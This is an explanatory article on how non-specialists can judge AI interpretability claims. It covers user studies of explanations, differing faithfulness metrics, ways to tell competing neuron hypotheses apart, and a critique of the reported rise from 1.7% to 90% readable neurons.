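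These results don't show that a lay reader could use ELIA, since computer science students are used to technical diagrams. Eidt and Feldhus found no significant link between experience and scores, but with 18 people a rank correlation must exceed about 0.47 to be significant, and theirs was 0.30. Scores were also close to 100%, which left little room for experience to make a difference. Most importantly, the questions tested whether students understood the page. A student can correctly report that the largest node is labelled "Texas" and still be unable to predict what the model will do next.

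### Whether explanations help people predict a model

Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation as a difference between two probabilities:

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

People make predictions about cases they haven't seen, with and without the explanation. If they are right 80% of the time with it and 75% without it, the explanation improves their accuracy by five percentage points. Reporting only the 80% would credit the explanation for what people could already do.

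*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses earlier studies in which people worked with an AI system. In some of these studies, people judged whether a review was positive or negative. Most types of explanation added almost nothing to what people could do alone on this task, presumably because they could read the review themselves. The paper recommends testing people without explanations first, which would have revealed the problem before the main study began.

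*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) measured how accurately 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers and how confident they were. The volunteers read a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted what GPT-4 would answer to a related question, even if they thought that answer was wrong. For example, the original question might be "Do all birds fly?" and the follow-up "Do some birds fly?" In a second phase, the volunteers also read GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

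| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Confidence rose sharply, but accuracy rose by only two points, or about 14 more correct answers out of 700. If we treat the answers as independent, a 95% interval for the change runs from about −3 to +7 points. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but their human results are too weak to establish this. Some of the extra confidence may have come from considering the same questions twice.

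Judging by their written reasons, the volunteers did well when an explanation gave a rule that also applied to the follow-up question, and badly when it contained a convincing detail that didn't determine GPT-4's answer. In one case, the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous.

AI judges are cheaper than volunteers, but a developer who tested explanations only on AI judges could greatly overestimate how much the explanations help people. On average, explanations raised the accuracy of Hong and Roth's weaker AI judge by about 30 points and that of the stronger one by about 15. The volunteers saw only some of the same questions, so their results aren't perfectly comparable with the AI judges'. On the questions the volunteers did answer, the AI judge's predictions matched theirs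 about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips.

GPT-4 wrote these explanations about itself, without access to its own activations. An explanation based on neurons or circuits might help more because it describes what happened inside the model, or less because it is harder to read. A developer should test whether people predict the model's behavior better with an explanation, rather than ask them whether it made things clearer.

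### Why one score is not enough

Researchers have no agreed measure of a good explanation, partly because they haven't agreed on what they are measuring. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, note that the basic terms have no universally accepted definitions. They use "explainability" for understanding why a system gave an output and "interpretability" for understanding how it works internally, but many others use the words interchangeably.

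Researchers use "faithfulness" for different measurements. Arora and colleagues use it for the share of a model's preference that remains when only the circuit is working normally. Eidt and Feldhus use it for the share of claims in a written explanation that agree with the analysis it describes. On ELIA's circuit pages, 297 of 308 claims (96%) agreed, compared with 89% for the heatmaps. Eidt and Feldhus's measurement is a sensible check for invented details, but an accurate description of a circuit graph scores 100% even if the graph misses half of the computation. A reader who sees "96% faithful" in a product brochure needs to know which measurement it refers to.

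People also want explanations for different purposes. For people who repair models, Barez and colleagues list a second difference, which is how often those people fix an error with an explanation minus how often they fix it without one. An explanation that points to a faulty component could do well on this measure yet be useless for predicting the model's other answers. A hospital might reasonably choose such an explanation, but a regulator who needs to know about untested prompts should not. There is no formula for converting points of one benefit into points of the other.

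The result also depends on how researchers measure it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that activation patching can give different results depending on how the experimenter alters the prompt and scores the output. Scores from two papers are therefore often not comparable, even when both report faithfulness for the same model.

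### When several explanations fit

A good experiment can still leave several explanations standing. Suppose removing a neuron makes "Austin" less likely in the Dallas example. The neuron might represent Texas, call for a capital city, or simply promote the word "Austin". All three accounts predict the result, and a researcher could write a convincing paragraph for any of them. More prompts can separate them:

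| What the neuron might do | Capital of the state containing Dallas | Capital of the state containing Oakland | State containing Dallas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represent Texas | "Austin" less likely | No change | "Texas" less likely |
| Call for a capital | "Austin" less likely | "Sacramento" less likely | No change |
| Promote "Austin" | "Austin" less likely | No change | No change |

A non-specialist doesn't need to run these experiments, but can ask which other explanations the researchers considered and which result ruled each one out.

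Hu and colleagues describe how neuroscientists dealt with a similar problem when studying a part of the mouse brain that plans movements. When they briefly silenced it on one side, its activity was disturbed but quickly recovered. This could mean that the silenced side had recovered by itself, or that the other side had restored it. They then silenced both sides, and the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. This supported the idea that either side could maintain the plan and restore the other.

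Further experiments sometimes can't settle which explanation is right, because the disagreement is about how to divide the model into parts. Two dictionaries trained on the same model can contain different features. Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what stays the same. Individual features can vary between dictionaries while the space of activations they cover remains similar, and the components of a circuit can change during training while its method stays the same. A non-specialist is therefore usually safer relying on a claim like "the model works out the state before the capital" than on a claim about what a particular feature means.

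### Questions worth asking

The following questions don't require any code, although the person who made the explanation may have to run another experiment to answer them.

| Question | A good answer | An answer to distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Does the explanation predict new cases? | "We wrote down our predictions first. People were right 80% of the time with the explanation and 60% without it." | "It fits all our examples." |
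| Does changing the named part change the behaviour as predicted? | "Replacing Texas with California changed the answer to Sacramento, and unrelated answers stayed the same." | "This part is active whenever the behaviour occurs." |
| Does a random direction or a simple prompt do as well? | "We tried both, and the named part did clearly better." | "We didn't compare it with anything." |
| How much is left unexplained? | "The circuit preserves 80% of the preference on these prompts. We don't know about others." | "We found the mechanism." |
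| Who chose the examples? | "We drew them at random, and outside raters judged them." | "These are our clearest cases." |

An explanation can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. Eidt and Feldhus found that removing the features and paths ELIA had identified had a substantially larger effect on the output than removing random ones. This is good evidence on the question of random baselines, but they used a set of exemplary prompts, so the result doesn't show how well ELIA works on prompts that users choose.

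The question about simple alternatives is easy to forget because it doesn't concern the explanation itself. Suppose a vendor amplifies a "politeness" feature and a chatbot becomes more polite. The buyer should ask whether writing "Be polite" in the chatbot's instructions would work as well. Arora and colleagues note that supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples, often outperform sparse dictionaries. The title of AxBench, a project listed on Neuronpedia, includes the phrase "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". A feature that works less well than a prompt may still teach researchers something about the model, but it isn't a good reason to buy a product.

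### From 1.7% to 90%

In October 2026, readers could easily get the impression that the share of readable neurons had risen from 1.7% to 90% in three years. thezvi warns that these figures are not an apples-to-apples comparison. Hindustan Times reports a third figure, which is closer to the original:

| | 2023 | 2026, same model | 2026, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |
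| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What was counted | Neurons | Neurons | Neuron poles |
| Test | A short description accounts for over half the variation in activation | One main meaning | One main job, often with small offshoots |
| Judged by | GPT-4 | Cammarata, with AI tools | Cammarata's preliminary audit |
| Sample | All 307,200 neurons | 500 neurons, at random | Preliminary |

Newer models can't explain most of the rise, because 68 of the 88 points came within GPT-2 XL. The sampling margin, about four points, is also too small to explain it. The remaining explanations are better tools and a looser test.

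The choice of test alone can make a large difference. OpenAI also used a stricter cut-off in 2023, a score of at least 0.8, which would have lowered the headline figure from 1.7% to about 0.3% with the same tools and neurons.

"One main meaning" is a different kind of test, and some neurons that failed the old one could pass it. In the earlier example of a neuron for Texas cities, the description "mentions of Dallas" accounted for only 37.5% of the variation, so the neuron would have failed the old test. Yet a person who looked at the same texts would probably conclude that the neuron has one main meaning.

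Researchers could separate the effect of better descriptions from the effect of the new test by writing new descriptions for the 500 sampled neurons and scoring them with the 2023 method. At the old rate of 1.7%, about eight or nine should pass. If 200 passed, better descriptions would account for the rise from 1.7% to 40%, and the new test for the other 30 points. If only 20 passed, nearly all of the rise would come from the new test.

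The remaining step, from 70% to 90%, involves a change of both model and unit. Each Qwen neuron has two poles, so if 90% of poles are clean, the share of neurons with two clean poles could be from 80% to 90%, depending on how often unclean poles occur in the same neuron. A neuron whose poles do different things also counts as two successes here, but it might look like one mixed neuron if whole neurons were counted.

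A label that fits old examples may not predict new ones. For example, an invented neuron from Hyperdimensional fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, which look unrelated, but Italy makes or grows them all. If "made in Italy" is the right label, the neuron should also fire for Italian espresso machines, but not for Belgian shotguns. The 90% is a count of labels and doesn't show how often they would pass such a test. Goodfire's November paper did test predictions and the effects of removing neurons, but on a different model.

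A random comparison would show how easily the raters accept a label. Researchers could make fake neurons by mixing texts from two unrelated ones, then slip them in among the real ones. Suppose the raters recognise every clean pole but also give 40% of the mixtures a single job. If the true share of clean poles is *x*, they will report

*x* + 0.4 × (1 − *x*)

A reported 90% then means that *x* is about 83%. If they accepted 80% of the mixtures, the true share would be only 50%.

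The neurons in the GPT-2 XL sample were chosen at random, so nobody hand-picked the examples. The famous cat-and-car neuron wasn't chosen that way, so it can't be used to estimate how common such neurons are. The raters are a bigger concern, because Cammarata works for Goodfire, which was valued at $1.25 billion in February, according to IBTimes UK. Outside raters would make the figures more convincing.

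Those raters would also need to agree by more than chance. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Suppose two people each say that 90% of poles have one job, and they agree on 90% of the poles. That sounds impressive, but two people who gave those answers at random would agree 82% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore

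(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

which is only moderate agreement.

The unexplained 30% of GPT-2 XL's neurons amounts to about 92,000 neurons. Neither audit covers what attention heads do or what neurons do in combination, so even explaining every neuron would not mean that researchers understood the whole model.

A journalist with no time for these checks could still look at who was excited about the essay. thezvi quotes Evžen Wybitul, who saw people at OpenAI who don't work on interpretability treat the essay as historic, while interpretability researchers called it fine. This is one person's impression of social media, but it is a reason to call a specialist before publishing. A more accurate headline would be "Researcher finds one main meaning in 70% of neurons sampled from an old AI model, using a new test".
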